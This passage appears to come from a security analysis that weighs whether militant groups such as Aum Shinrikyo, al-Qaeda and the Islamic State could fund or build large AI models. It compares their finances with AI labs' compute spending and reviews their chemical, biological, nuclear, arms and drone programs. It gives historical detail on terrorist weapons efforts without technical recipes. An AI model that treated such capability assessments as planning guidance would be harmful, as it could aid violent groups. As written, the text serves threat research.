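| Al-Shabaab, yearly revenue, 2025 | $100 million to $200 million | same | 14 to 29 | 0.7 to 1.4 times | 2% to 4% |
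| JNIM, one ransom, 2025 | $50 million | same | 7 | 35% | 1% |
| Islamic State, core reserves, early 2025 | $10 million | same | 1.4 | 7% | 0.2% |

Adjusting for inflation makes the older groups look richer. Without the adjustment, al-Qaeda's yearly budget was about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute. The Islamic State's 2014 revenue was about 13 times MiniMax's spending and 38 percent of OpenAI's. The adjusted amounts better indicate what an equally rich group could buy now, since no amount of money would have bought a modern language model in 1995 or 2014.

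Exchange rates affect Aum's figure as much as inflation does. The yen was unusually strong in 1995, and Japanese prices have risen much less than American prices since then. At 150 yen to the dollar, about the average rate in 2025, 100 billion yen is worth $670 million. That would still cover MiniMax's R&D compute for more than four years, but only if Aum could have sold everything it owned at the estimated value. The bankruptcy suggests that it could not.

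The number of groups that money alone rules out depends on whether they could rent chips or would have to buy them. Several groups could have found the $7 million needed with rented chips, including al-Qaeda before 2001 and JNIM after the ransom. Even the Islamic State's depleted reserves would cover it. But a group that had to buy its chips would need about $60 million for those alone. To raise that, al-Qaeda would have had to save everything left after its payments to the Taliban for roughly two to three years, spending nothing on camps, salaries or attacks.

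Many more groups could not afford a follower lab's budget. Al-Shabaab's entire income is close to what MiniMax spent on R&D compute, so it could afford at most a small fraction of such a program. Among groups without a government sponsor, only the Islamic State at its height clearly had enough income, and Aum might have had enough assets for a few years. If a follower lab now spends $450 million a year or more, the Islamic State would have needed about a sixth of its 2014 revenue, in 2025 dollars, to match that spending. It might have afforded this in a good year, but probably not while fighting on several fronts.

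No militant group has had enough money to compete with the frontier labs of 2026. After adjusting for inflation, the Islamic State's revenue in 2014 was about half of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The same revenue would have covered less than four weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### How long the money lasted

The Islamic State lost its wealth almost as quickly as it had gained it. Its revenue fell by more than half between 2014 and 2016 as it lost people to tax and oil to sell. By November 2016 it had lost 62 percent of its peak territory in Iraq and 30 percent in Syria, and ICSR correctly predicted that losing Mosul would hurt its finances further. The group was rich for about three years, which would be long enough to train one model if money were the only obstacle. But a follower lab has to spend every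 year because its models soon fall behind.

Aum's wealth was just as easy to lose, but for a different reason. Its property was in Japan, and it could keep its land and shops only as long as the authorities did not connect it with its crimes. The government left Aum largely alone until the subway attack. By the end of March 1996, just over a year after the attack, a Tokyo court had ordered the organization to dissolve and declared it bankrupt.

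Secret savings are safer from air strikes and courts, but a group can still lose them. The Islamic State's Afghan branch reportedly lost control of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after police arrested several people and nobody else could open their digital wallets. Groups let few people reach their money to protect it from spies and thieves, so each arrest puts more of it at risk.

The core of the Islamic State shows no sign of regaining its wealth. The Monitoring Team's report for the first half of 2026 describes the group as weaker after losing several leaders, according to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

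Al-Shabaab is the main exception among groups without a government sponsor. It has taxed large parts of Somalia for more than 15 years, despite repeated offensives and air strikes. Governments told the team in 2025 that killing its leaders was unlikely to weaken it much. It could plan a project that takes several years, which the Islamic State could not safely do. But its income has never come near the Islamic State's peak, and it needs most of its money to fight the Somali government.

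## What did Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programs achieve for their money?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and graduates of leading Japanese universities, and between 1990 and 1995 it worked on five kinds of weapon. Its chemical weapons killed 21 people in two attacks, by the Japanese government's count. The biological program is not known to have killed anyone, the rifle factory apparently fell far short of its target, and the laser and nuclear projects produced nothing.

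*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the fullest account of this work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the group, including some on death row. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation researcher who worked on the early stages of the study, discusses its lessons in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He writes that apparently nobody had questioned these members in detail about the biological program before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical program, which had killed people.

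### The scientists and the insiders

Aum organized itself as a government in waiting, with 24 ministries and similar bodies. The Ministry of Science and Technology had more than 300 members, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its head, Hideo Murai, had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better research facilities than his university. Fumihiro Joyu, whom Aum made its minister of public relations, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Waseda University and had been an engineer at Japan's space agency.

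Aum deliberately recruited graduate students in the sciences by promising them unlimited funds and the chance to do original research, according to RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005). The offer appealed to people who expected to spend years in minor roles in someone else's laboratory. RAND considers many of them second-rate because they were not leaders in their fields, though they had attended good universities. Its count of more than 300 scientists in Aum is probably too high, because the Senate investigators gave a similar number for Aum's whole science ministry and wrote only that it included "a number of skilled scientists".

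Very few of Aum's roughly 10,000 members in Japan worked on its secret chemical and biological programs. Volders (2019) collected specialists' estimates of how many did in *Building the Bomb*, a doctoral thesis on nuclear terrorism. The highest is 50 to 80 people, including assistants, or less than 1 percent of the members in Japan. Only five to ten of those people were leaders.

Aum chose the insiders mainly for their loyalty. Marc Sageman, one of Danzig's co-authors, told Volders that Tsuchiya was "probably the only guy that could do anything" in the chemical program. Aum seemed to have hundreds of scientists, but its most important project therefore depended on one capable chemist.

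### Five programs and their costs

| Program | Leading figures | Active | Estimated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Seiichi Endo | 1990 and 1992–1993 | $10 million | Several attacks, no known deaths |
| Chemical | Masami Tsuchiya, Hideo Murai | 1990–1995, with interruptions | $60 million | Two sarin attacks that killed 21 people |
| Rifles | Kiyohide Hayakawa acquired the technology | 1994–1995 | Unknown | Parts and some finished guns, out of a planned 1,000 |
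| Lasers | Hayakawa collected information | 1992–1994 | Unknown | No weapon |
| Nuclear | Hayakawa | 1992–1994 | Unknown | No weapon and very little uranium |

The two cost figures, which Volders reports as specialists' estimates, total $70 million, or about $150 million in 2025 dollars. That is close to MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. The biological program alone cost as much as three of the small training runs described earlier. The true total may be lower, since Bleek writes only that Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

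If the estimates are right, Aum spent about 7 percent of its reported wealth on the two programs, so it could have paid for more. Volders argues that it used the money badly. Aum spread its funds among weapons projects, land, court cases and support for members living in its communes, when it might have given its few capable scientists better working conditions.

Aum also got much less destruction for its money than al-Qaeda did. The September 11 attacks killed almost 3,000 people and cost less than 1 percent of the estimated cost of Aum's chemical program. A group that cared only about killing people would have had little reason to copy Aum.

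The rifle program had the most workers and apparently the easiest task, since Aum was copying an existing Russian weapon and had blueprints. Police said more than 100 members took part, more than the highest estimate for the chemical and biological programs combined. The members started making parts in July 1994 and planned to make as many as 1,000 rifles. Police found parts and some finished guns in 1995. After the police raided Aum on March 22 of that year, its intelligence minister ordered members to throw the weapons and machine tools into a reservoir.

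The laser program consisted mostly of attempts to get information from other people. Members went to Moscow to interview Nikolay Basov, a Nobel laureate in physics. In November 1994, Aum members allegedly broke into the laser laboratory of the electronics company NEC, and police identified a suspect because he had left his portable computer at the scene. The police also found the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for major electronics and chemical companies. Aum evidently had contacts in the right industries, but it did not produce a laser weapon.

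Aum first tried to get a nuclear weapon from Russia. Asahara led a delegation there in 1992 and met senior officials. RAND reports that one of them, the head of Russia's Security Council, received between $500,000 and $1 million from Aum. Hayakawa made eight trips to Russia in 1994, and his notebook included a question about the price of a warhead and a figure of $15 million. Nobody sold him one, and RAND suggests that the Russians may have suspected Aum of working for a foreign intelligence service, or that Aum's contacts may not have been senior enough.

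Aum also considered building a nuclear bomb itself, although RAND found no clear case of a nuclear physicist among Aum's Japanese scientists. In 1993, Aum bought a sheep farm in Australia, and Asahara took 25 people there to look for uranium. They found little, and Aum abandoned the search when Australia refused to let key members return. Asahara had predicted that the final war would begin in 1995, and the chemical program was much further along, so Aum concentrated on that.

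### Why the biological program failed

Seiichi Endo, who led the biological program, had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then viruses, but the program depended on growing bacteria. Danzig said at the launch of his study that this takes "a hands-on feel", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo lacked this tacit knowledge despite his scientific training in a nearby field.

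The group then moved to large-scale production before it had any evidence that its product worked. Bleek reports an estimate by Danzig and colleagues that Aum made 450 metric tons of one supposed biological weapon. Mice that received it showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become sick. Aum sprayed the material around the Tokyo region in 1990 anyway, and apparently nobody fell ill. According to Volders, members had started to look into whether such a weapon was feasible only a few weeks before the attack.

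Aum repeated the mistake in 1993, although it had had three years since the first effort to learn that it should test first. It produced 10 to 20 tons of a second biological agent, again without evidence that the material could hurt anyone, and the attacks again failed.

Secrecy made such errors harder to catch. Most members did not know the weapons programs existed, so scientists elsewhere in Aum could not help or point out mistakes. The insiders also knew little about each other's work. When one assistant asked what they were making, his superior told him not to bother with such questions. The insiders often tried to do jobs themselves that outside specialists could have done better. The secrecy protected Aum from informers, but it also delayed any proper technical review until a project was nearly finished.

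The people who knew about a project had reasons to lie. Endo and Tsuchiya were rivals for Asahara's favor, and Volders describes insiders who withheld information, sabotaged one another and exaggerated their results. Asahara may have encouraged the competition to get faster results. Failure could also bring severe punishment. Endo convinced his colleagues that he had obtained a working biological agent when he had not, and several later testified that they believed they were spraying a working agent.

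Asahara kept changing what he wanted. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who had covered Aum since before it was widely known in Japan, said that he acted on impulse without considering the consequences (*Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says*, The Japan Times, 2003). A senior member told Danzig's team that the group's activities depended on Asahara's mood. In 1993, for example, when Aum learned that a machine from a European company would take two months to arrive, Asahara ordered members to build one themselves. Their version broke down repeatedly.

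Few of his followers could object. Egawa describes members who went without food or sleep during long religious training and learned to treat their doubts as a test of faith. Many had given Aum everything they owned and cut ties with their families. These methods kept people in the group, but tired and frightened researchers are unlikely to tell their leader that his plan will fail.

Fear of the police also delayed Aum's weapons programs. In the fall of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities. The biological program did not resume until 1992, more than a year later.

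The police were otherwise very lenient with Aum. Japanese law gave religious organizations strong protection, and officers were reluctant to investigate them. In 1993, neighbors of an Aum building in Tokyo complained about a foul smell from one of the failed biological attacks. Police took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack in 1995. Egawa adds that some of Aum's crimes were so careless that they misled investigators. One of the members who murdered an anti-Aum lawyer in 1989 dropped an Aum badge at the scene, and many people thought the clue was too obvious for the group to be responsible.

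### The chemical program and its victims

The chemical program went better partly because Tsuchiya was working in the field he had trained in. Danzig also thought the work was more forgiving, because a trained chemist can follow written instructions, whereas growing bacteria depends more on practice. The program may also have had outside help. John Parachini, a RAND researcher whom Volders cites, suggests that Aum learned the most when it obtained a formula from Russia, although nobody has publicly confirmed that Aum had such a formula.

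Tsuchiya's success in the laboratory did not carry over to mass production. Aum built a large plant, but running a factory takes different skills from making a small amount of a chemical. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist, told Volders that running a factory requires a chemical engineer. Aum often relied on loyal members with little training to run and maintain its installations, and it had at least one accidental leak. The authorities then detected traces of chemicals used in the work, and Aum dismantled the plant before it had served its purpose.

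Aum could still make smaller amounts of sarin. On June 27, 1994, members released it in a residential area of Matsumoto, killing 8 people and injuring 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency. The agency counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured in the Tokyo subway attack of March 20, 1995. The Tokyo injury figure covers people who received official compensation. The Star's *30 years after the sarin attack* (2025) gives a more recent count of 14 killed and more than 6,000 injured. Some survivors still had symptoms 25 years later.

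Police did not connect Aum with the Matsumoto attack until after the Tokyo subway attack, but by March 1995 they were planning to raid Aum's compounds over other crimes. Followers in the Japanese military warned the group, which then attacked the subway in a hurry, apparently to distract the police. The sarin was only about a third as strong as Aum had intended. With more time, the group might have killed many more people.

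These attacks are the main reason not to dismiss Aum's scientists as incompetent. One capable chemist, a few assistants and a generous budget were enough to carry out two deadly attacks, even in a badly managed organization. But the project that needed a larger skilled workforce and long, steady operation failed.

### The computer business

Aum's most successful technical work was ordinary commercial programming, and most of what outsiders know about it dates from after the attacks. The computer shops Aum ran before 1995 gave it income and experience buying hardware in bulk, but selling computers requires little of the expertise needed to develop software.

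After police arrested Aum's leaders, junior members who had not taken part in the subway attack revived the shops and founded software companies. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) describes five companies, known together as the M Group, which won their first contracts in 1996. Police suspected that Aum followers had written programs for more than 90 companies and government bodies, including the carmaker Honda, the telephone company NTT and Japan's Defense Agency. No customer had complained about the work before investigators revealed the connection to Aum in 2000.

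*From Sarin to Software* reports that the M Group had about 40 software designers, all Aum members who worked for little or no pay. This allowed it to charge up to a third less than its competitors. Japan had a shortage of software engineers, and large technology companies commonly passed government work down through several layers of subcontractors, so the customer at the top often did not know who was writing the code.

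Police uncovered the business when they raided eight Aum facilities in February 2000. One company operated from a Tokyo apartment where four members lived and worked. The member who rented it had told the landlord's agent that he did not belong to Aum and would live there alone. According to The Japan Times' *State agencies did business with Aum company* (2000), the company usually used another name on receipts and other documents to hide its link to Aum. Its customer list also included the ministries of education, construction, and posts and telecommunications.

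Aum members were subcontractors on a network linking 20 army garrisons, and the Defense Agency postponed its introduction after learning that they had written part of the software, according to Computing's *Cult fears stall Japanese roll out*. The Irish Times' *Cult had access to police secrets* reports that the police had paid Aum two million yen, about £16,000, for software. Police also found that Aum's programmers had collected information on nuclear facilities and on 75 researchers who worked with radioactive materials or in related fields. A spokesman said the group wanted to know how to respond to accidents.

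Nobody seems to have established how large the business was. A New York Times article reproduced in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* says its customers included at least 10 government agencies and more than 80 major companies. Another report in the same collection gives a total of 190. The figures may cover different companies, or include customers who bought through a contractor and never dealt with Aum.

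Of the three main groups compared here, Aum came closest to sustained commercial computing work. Its programmers satisfied demanding customers for about four years, most of whom didn't know who they were. The M Group had about twice as many designers as Meta's OPT-175B paper had authors, but those authors were AI researchers, while Aum's programmers wrote parts of conventional systems designed by others. The business is good evidence that a militant group's members can do competent software work, but only weak evidence that they could do AI research.

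### Was Aum's failure typical?

Some researchers take Aum as evidence that advanced weapons are very hard for militant groups to build. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, points out that the biological program failed despite impressive resources, dedicated people and strong motivation. Bleek finds some comfort in the number of separate obstacles, since a better decision at any one point would not have been enough. If Endo had obtained a dangerous agent, he would probably have struggled to grow it, and even if he had succeeded, Aum would probably have failed to spread it effectively.

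Others think Aum used its resources unusually badly. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame unchecked fantasy, ideological constraints and erratic leadership for the failure of its nuclear and chemical engineering. Another group might have none of these problems. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011) that a saner Aum could have done far more damage. Bleek partly shares this concern, attributing Aum's struggles as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the work. Danzig was struck that the group kept returning to these weapons after so many failures.

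The software companies support this second view. Once Asahara was in prison and paying customers decided what to build, Aum's members delivered usable software. Writing business software is much easier than developing a new weapon, and the programmers had to hide only who they were. Still, the comparison suggests that poor leadership explains a substantial part of the earlier failures.

Volders offers a reason to doubt that a better-run group would have attempted the same weapons programs. Asahara's authority let Aum spend tens of millions of dollars on these weapons without much opposition, and his beliefs made the weapons attractive. A more practical leader might have managed the programs better, but he might also have decided they were too expensive and bought guns instead. If so, the groups most likely to start such a project are among the least likely to finish it. The argument is weaker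 for a large AI model, because a practical leader could want one for propaganda, planning or fraud. But he would also be more likely to realize that he could download a model instead of training one.

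## What did al-Qaeda's weapons research amount to?

Al-Qaeda worked on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in Afghanistan for about three years before the American-led invasion of October 2001. The biological project got furthest, with a laboratory in Kandahar and a trained man in charge, but there is no good evidence that it led to a usable weapon. The chemical work produced small amounts of simple poisons, and the nuclear effort consisted mostly of conversations and documents. Al-Qaeda seems to have spent very little on this work, whereas Aum spent an estimated $70 million on its chemical and biological programs.

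Much of the evidence comes from computers and papers that al-Qaeda left behind. In November 2001, the night before Kabul fell, thieves took two computers from the group's central office there. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, bought them for $1,100, according to ArtsJournal (2004). One had belonged mostly to Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, and contained nearly a thousand documents. Soldiers and other journalists found more papers in abandoned houses and camps.

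### The biological project

In April 1999 Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book on biological weapons. He admitted that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept warning that they were simple to make. He thought finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to get such a weapon. The two men started a project the following month and called it Yogurt.

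*Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, written by chemical-defense specialist René Pita and terrorism researcher Rohan Gunaratna for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes these messages and reports that Yogurt's budget in the documents was $2,000 to $4,000. For comparison, in another message from the same computer, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office*, Zawahiri demanded that a subordinate explain a $756 cell-phone bill.

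That was only a proposed start-up budget, and the project must have cost more once it had a laboratory. But even at a hundred times the higher figure, it would have cost al-Qaeda no more than the September 11 attacks.

The first specialist was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He traveled to Europe for the project and wrote to Zawahiri about his progress, which was slight. He failed to get the bacteria he was looking for, complained about his lack of money, and asked for more. Zawahiri was unhappy with his results and his attitude, and dismissed him in 2000.

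To find al-Qaeda's next recruit, Atef asked Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks, who asked the operational leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia. The Jemaah Islamiyah leader proposed Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Sufaat had a bachelor's degree from a California university, so he was less qualified than Ahmed. He replaced Ahmed, though by some accounts the two worked in parallel, each reporting to Zawahiri without knowing about the other.

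The best official account of how far al-Qaeda got is the WMD Commission's *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, part of a 2005 report to the US president on intelligence failures. The commission called the biological program extensive and well organized. The program had run for two years before September 11 and used several sites, two of which had commercial equipment and specially trained staff. Al-Qaeda had what it needed for limited, basic production of one dangerous agent, which the commission did not name. According to some reports, the group had also isolated the agent, but the commission was unsure how reliable those reports were.

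*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders his work had succeeded. His claim is weak evidence, because Aum's Seiichi Endo convinced his colleagues that his own work had succeeded when it had not, and Sufaat had a similar reason to please his superiors.

The invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the Kandahar laboratory. Sufaat fled to Pakistan and then to Indonesia, where he asked a relative of Jemaah Islamiyah's operational leader to help him start again. The relative, who worked at a microbiology institute, refused. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001, about two months after the invasion began, and held him for almost seven years. Pita and Gunaratna found no sign that the project recovered.

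### The chemical and nuclear efforts

The chemical work depended on Abu Khabab, an Egyptian whose real name was Midhat Mursi. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Midhat Mursi al-Sayyid ‘Umar* (2011) describes him as the head of al-Qaeda's chemical program and its expert on bombs, chemicals and biology. A large organization would divide these jobs among several departments. He is best known for a videotape of an experiment in which gas killed a dog.

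Before the war, American analysts believed that al-Qaeda had small quantities of toxic chemicals but doubted that it could carry out attacks with advanced ones. The WMD Commission found that searches of the camps gave the analysts little reason to change their minds. Aum had gone considerably further by 1994, with one good chemist and a much larger budget.

The nuclear effort began earlier, when al-Qaeda was based in Sudan. Its buyers there were not physicists, and swindlers took advantage of them. RAND reports that sellers apparently offered bin Laden's chief aide on nuclear matters low-grade reactor fuel that was useless for an ordinary nuclear bomb. Others sold the group "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that was usually either fictitious or radioactive waste.

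In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda looked for advice instead. Abu Khabab, who knew little about nuclear weapons, suggested asking "our Pakistani friends". In August 2001 bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a recently retired Pakistani nuclear scientist. Mahmood could explain what facilities a nuclear program would need, but he was an expert in processing nuclear material, not in designing bombs. RAND points out that teams, not individuals, have led every successful nuclear weapons program.

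In November 2001, bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* notes that neither program was advanced enough at the time to serve as one. In May 2002, experts from the CIA and the US Department of Energy found no credible information that al-Qaeda had obtained a nuclear weapon or the material for one.

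### A few people working apart

Senior leaders ran the most ambitious projects themselves and hid them from the rest of the organization. The secrecy worked well. One American counterterrorism official told the WMD Commission that intelligence agencies "entirely missed" the size and scope of the biological program, and would have kept missing it without a few papers found in Afghanistan. Even a major intelligence target can evidently hide a small technical project for two years.

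The same arrangement hurt the research. Pita and Gunaratna argue that building a biological weapon requires people from several disciplines, and that even the American and Soviet programs, which had such teams, abandoned some lines of work when they ran into problems. Al-Qaeda relied on one or two people with relevant training. Nobody near Sufaat could have checked his results, and he had no deputy to continue the work when he had to flee.

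Aum's secrecy caused similar trouble, but Aum had its own scientists and could have asked more of them for help. Al-Qaeda had to look outside for almost every skill. Its recruiters concentrated on Pakistani and Indonesian scientists, most of whom had careers to lose. Several of the approaches researchers have described ended in refusal or disappointment.

### Research against cheaper attacks

The September 11 hijackers used existing airliners, so the plot required training, travel and careful coordination but no research. Its leaders could judge in advance whether each part was likely to work. A biological weapon might have taken years and then failed, which made the hijackings an easy choice for a group that spent its money as quickly as donors supplied it.

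Stenersen's University of Oslo thesis, *Al-Qaeda's Quest for Non-Conventional Weapons, 1996-2006* (2007), found that al-Qaeda preferred conventional weapons at every level of the organization. It gives two reasons why a network like al-Qaeda innovates so little. The network operates in many countries, so it can move to an easier target when one becomes too well defended, whereas a group confined to one place might need a new weapon. Its branches are also loosely connected, so it needs attacks that the public will immediately recognize as al-Qaeda's, which favors familiar methods.

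An al-Qaeda memo on a laptop seized in Pakistan in 2004 told members to use what was available and not waste time on what was out of reach. The political scientist John Mueller quotes the memo in *Nuclear Bunkum*, an article in The American Conservative. He adds that some of bin Laden's associates wanted unconventional weapons in the 1990s, but that bin Laden reportedly refused to pay for them.

Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's search for al-Qaeda's unconventional weapons after 2001, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that the group's leaders picked weapons for their effect on a particular target rather than for convenience. His example is a Bahraini cell's plan to release poison gas in the New York subway, which Zawahiri cancelled because he wanted "something better". Mowatt-Larssen also thinks most analysts would have dismissed the September 11 plot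 beforehand as too elaborate.

He is probably right about the leaders' ambition. But September 11 was difficult because it required organizing people, which al-Qaeda had done before. The canceled subway plot shows only that Zawahiri was willing to wait, and the budget suggests that he was unwilling to pay for years of laboratory work.

### Was the program serious?

Mowatt-Larssen calls the nuclear effort patient and the biological project sophisticated. His evidence is mainly about intent and management. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty, and Zawahiri personally supervised the biological work. Harmouch goes further, writing that al-Qaeda did not lack technical capability, and that it never attacked the United States with such weapons because American and allied agencies dismantled its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists.

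Peter Bergen, a journalist who has written several books on al-Qaeda, called the research "strictly an amateur affair" in a 2010 article for the Combating Terrorism Center. He pointed to its tiny budget and poor results, and reported that some of al-Qaeda's leaders privately held the same view. He thought the nuclear effort never got beyond talk and that bin Laden's claims to the contrary were psychological warfare.

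The two sides often disagree about the facts of particular cases. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan and that a test found it genuine. The story comes from Jamal al-Fadl, who left al-Qaeda after stealing $110,000 from it. According to RAND, he testified that he did not know whether the sale went through. Mueller cites the alleged buyer and a Sudanese intelligence agent, who both say the sale never happened.

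Harmouch also cites the arrest of José Padilla in 2002 over an alleged plot involving a radioactive bomb, and the discovery of a poison laboratory in Britain. Bergen replies that prosecutors dropped the bomb allegation before Padilla's trial. In the British case, a government scientist testified that the defendants never had the poison ricin, and the court convicted only one man, of a lesser charge.

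The same documents can support different views of al-Qaeda's weapons research. CNN asked three experts to review hundreds of documents from a house in Kabul and reported that al-Qaeda had a "serious weapons program". One of the three, the physicist David Albright, later said the bomb designs in one captured document would not have worked.

The critics have the stronger case on capability. Harmouch's explanation cannot account for Ahmed, who failed, ran short of money and lost his job more than a year before the invasion. Some of those who credit the intelligence agencies used to run them. Harmouch quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who attributes the absence of attacks after 2001 mainly to the CIA and the NSA.

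But the critics rely heavily on one budget figure from the first weeks of the biological project, and "amateur" is a poor description of everything the WMD Commission found two years later. A project can have trained staff, working equipment and close attention from the group's second-in-command and still be far from producing a weapon. Nobody knows how much further Sufaat would have got with another two or three years in Kandahar.

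### What al-Qaeda adds to the case of Aum

RAND concluded from Aum and al-Qaeda that significant resources and a sanctuary do not guarantee success. That is a fair conclusion about Aum. But RAND assumed that al-Qaeda had a fortune of possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, which the 9/11 Commission's staff could not find, and the group spent hardly any of the money it did have on weapons research. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded program could have achieved.

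Al-Qaeda's weapons research is better evidence of what a militant group's leaders are willing to fund. Its leaders behaved much like the practical leader Volders imagined, who would have bought guns instead. They were curious enough to begin the research, but they spent little on it and concentrated on hijackings and truck bombs. The $1.5 million for uranium, which al-Qaeda may never have paid, is worth a little over $3 million today, less than half the cost of the small training run. Some stories describe much larger payments for finished nuclear weapons. In one, bin Laden gave Chechens $30 million and two tons of opium for 20 warheads. Mueller doubts these stories because al-Qaeda never used such a weapon and left no trace of one in Afghanistan.

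Al-Qaeda also cut its own research short. It started the biological project about three years after arriving in Afghanistan, and its September 11 attacks then provoked the invasion that closed the laboratory. A group needs to be left alone to do this kind of research, but al-Qaeda's main activity was attacking countries that could strike back.

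## What did the Islamic State build when it ruled territory?

Between 2014 and 2017 the Islamic State had more resources than Aum or al-Qaeda ever had. It held cities with foundries and workshops, a large university, and a population of millions that it could tax and hire from. It used these resources to mass-produce mortar rounds and rockets, assemble a fleet of armed drones and make chemical weapons. The arms factories and drones worked well for their purpose, but the chemical weapons were crude, and the group's more original engineering projects seem to have failed.

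The Committee for Military Development and Production oversaw all this work. According to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*, its budget was more than $1 million a month, plus extra money for raw materials. Payroll records list over 1,000 people in production.

If the regular budget was close to $1 million a month, it came to about $12 million a year, or roughly 1 percent of the group's revenue. Aum spent about as much each year on its chemical program alone, if the estimates are right. The regular budget was about a tenth of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. Nobody has published the size of the extra funds, so the total may be much higher.

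### The arms factories

Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) reports on six weapons factories that its investigators visited over six days in November 2016, after following the Iraqi army into eastern Mosul. They recorded more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds at various stages of production and concluded that the Islamic State had made tens of thousands in the months before the battle. They extrapolated that estimate from a small area, but the dates on the weapons support it. Most of the finished mortar rounds were only a few weeks old, so the factories had kept working after the offensive began.

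The factories ranged from foundries of about 10,000 square meters to workshops the size of a large living room. Each did one stage of the work and passed the unfinished items on, so parts from one workshop had to fit parts from another, possibly in a different city. A central standards office issued written specifications and placed inspectors in every factory, who labeled each item that passed. The investigators measured finished weapons and found that most matched the specifications to a tenth of a millimeter.

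Factory managers also filled in a standard form for the central office, with columns for items made, items rejected by inspectors, reasons for any stoppage, and injuries. A factory manager in Mosul had an inspector in the building who reported to someone else. Aum had no such check on Seiichi Endo's claims about his biological agent.

Some of the paperwork was for show. Conflict Armament Research suggests that uniform paint, labels and branding helped convince fighters they served a real state. The forms alone would be weak evidence of good management, but the measurements confirm that the system worked.

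James Beavan, then the organization's director, told von Hein in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* that the production was "way beyond what we have seen before" from an insurgent force. He also said that most of the group's commanders were former Iraqi army or intelligence officers. They had learned to run large organizations at a government's expense, and few militant groups can recruit many such people.

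Making mortar rounds also suited this kind of management. Armies have used mortars for more than a century, so the group already knew its product could work. An inspector could weigh and measure a finished round within minutes. Faults in a large model are much harder to spot during training, and the team starts without a written specification of exactly what a good result looks like.

### The drone program

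The Islamic State's armed drones surprised its enemies in late 2016, but the group had been planning them for at least a year. The Combating Terrorism Center analyzed 21 documents from a drone workshop near Mosul University, most of them from 2015. They include a four-page form on which operators recorded the type of mission, checked their equipment, and noted whether the flight succeeded and what they learned. The form already had a box for bombing missions. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked the arms committee to give the drone unit whatever it needed.

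The center warns that the 21 documents are probably a tiny fraction of the program's files. Both completed forms describe training flights, so they show more about how the group prepared its pilots than about how it fought.

The group's use of the drones grew quickly. In October 2016 a bomb hidden in a captured drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), the most detailed study of the program, reports that by the spring of 2017 the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, recalled a day when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance on Mosul nearly stopped. Military officials believed the bombings killed more than a dozen people in all. The bombings wounded many more, and a surgeon at one Mosul hospital estimated that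 it received at least ten victims a day.

The group did this mainly by adapting hobby drones that anyone could buy. An industry specialist told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could have assembled the equipment. Commercial manufacturers had already solved the hard problems of stable flight, cameras and radio control, so the group could concentrate on small changes and training pilots. The closest parallel in AI is fine-tuning an existing model.

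The drone program was also cheap. Financial records from Mosul show spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Renting the chips for the small training run would cost that much within hours. The records may cover only part of the program, since one buyer ordered more than $16,000 worth of parts from a single company in one day. By comparison, the US Defense Department started a $700 million program to find ways to stop small drones.

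The group's advantage did not last. In the summer of 2017, American aircraft destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who obtained, armed or distributed the drones. That September, observers reported only seven Islamic State drones. Rassler attributes part of the decline to the loss of surprise, and the group was also losing its cities by then.

### The chemical program

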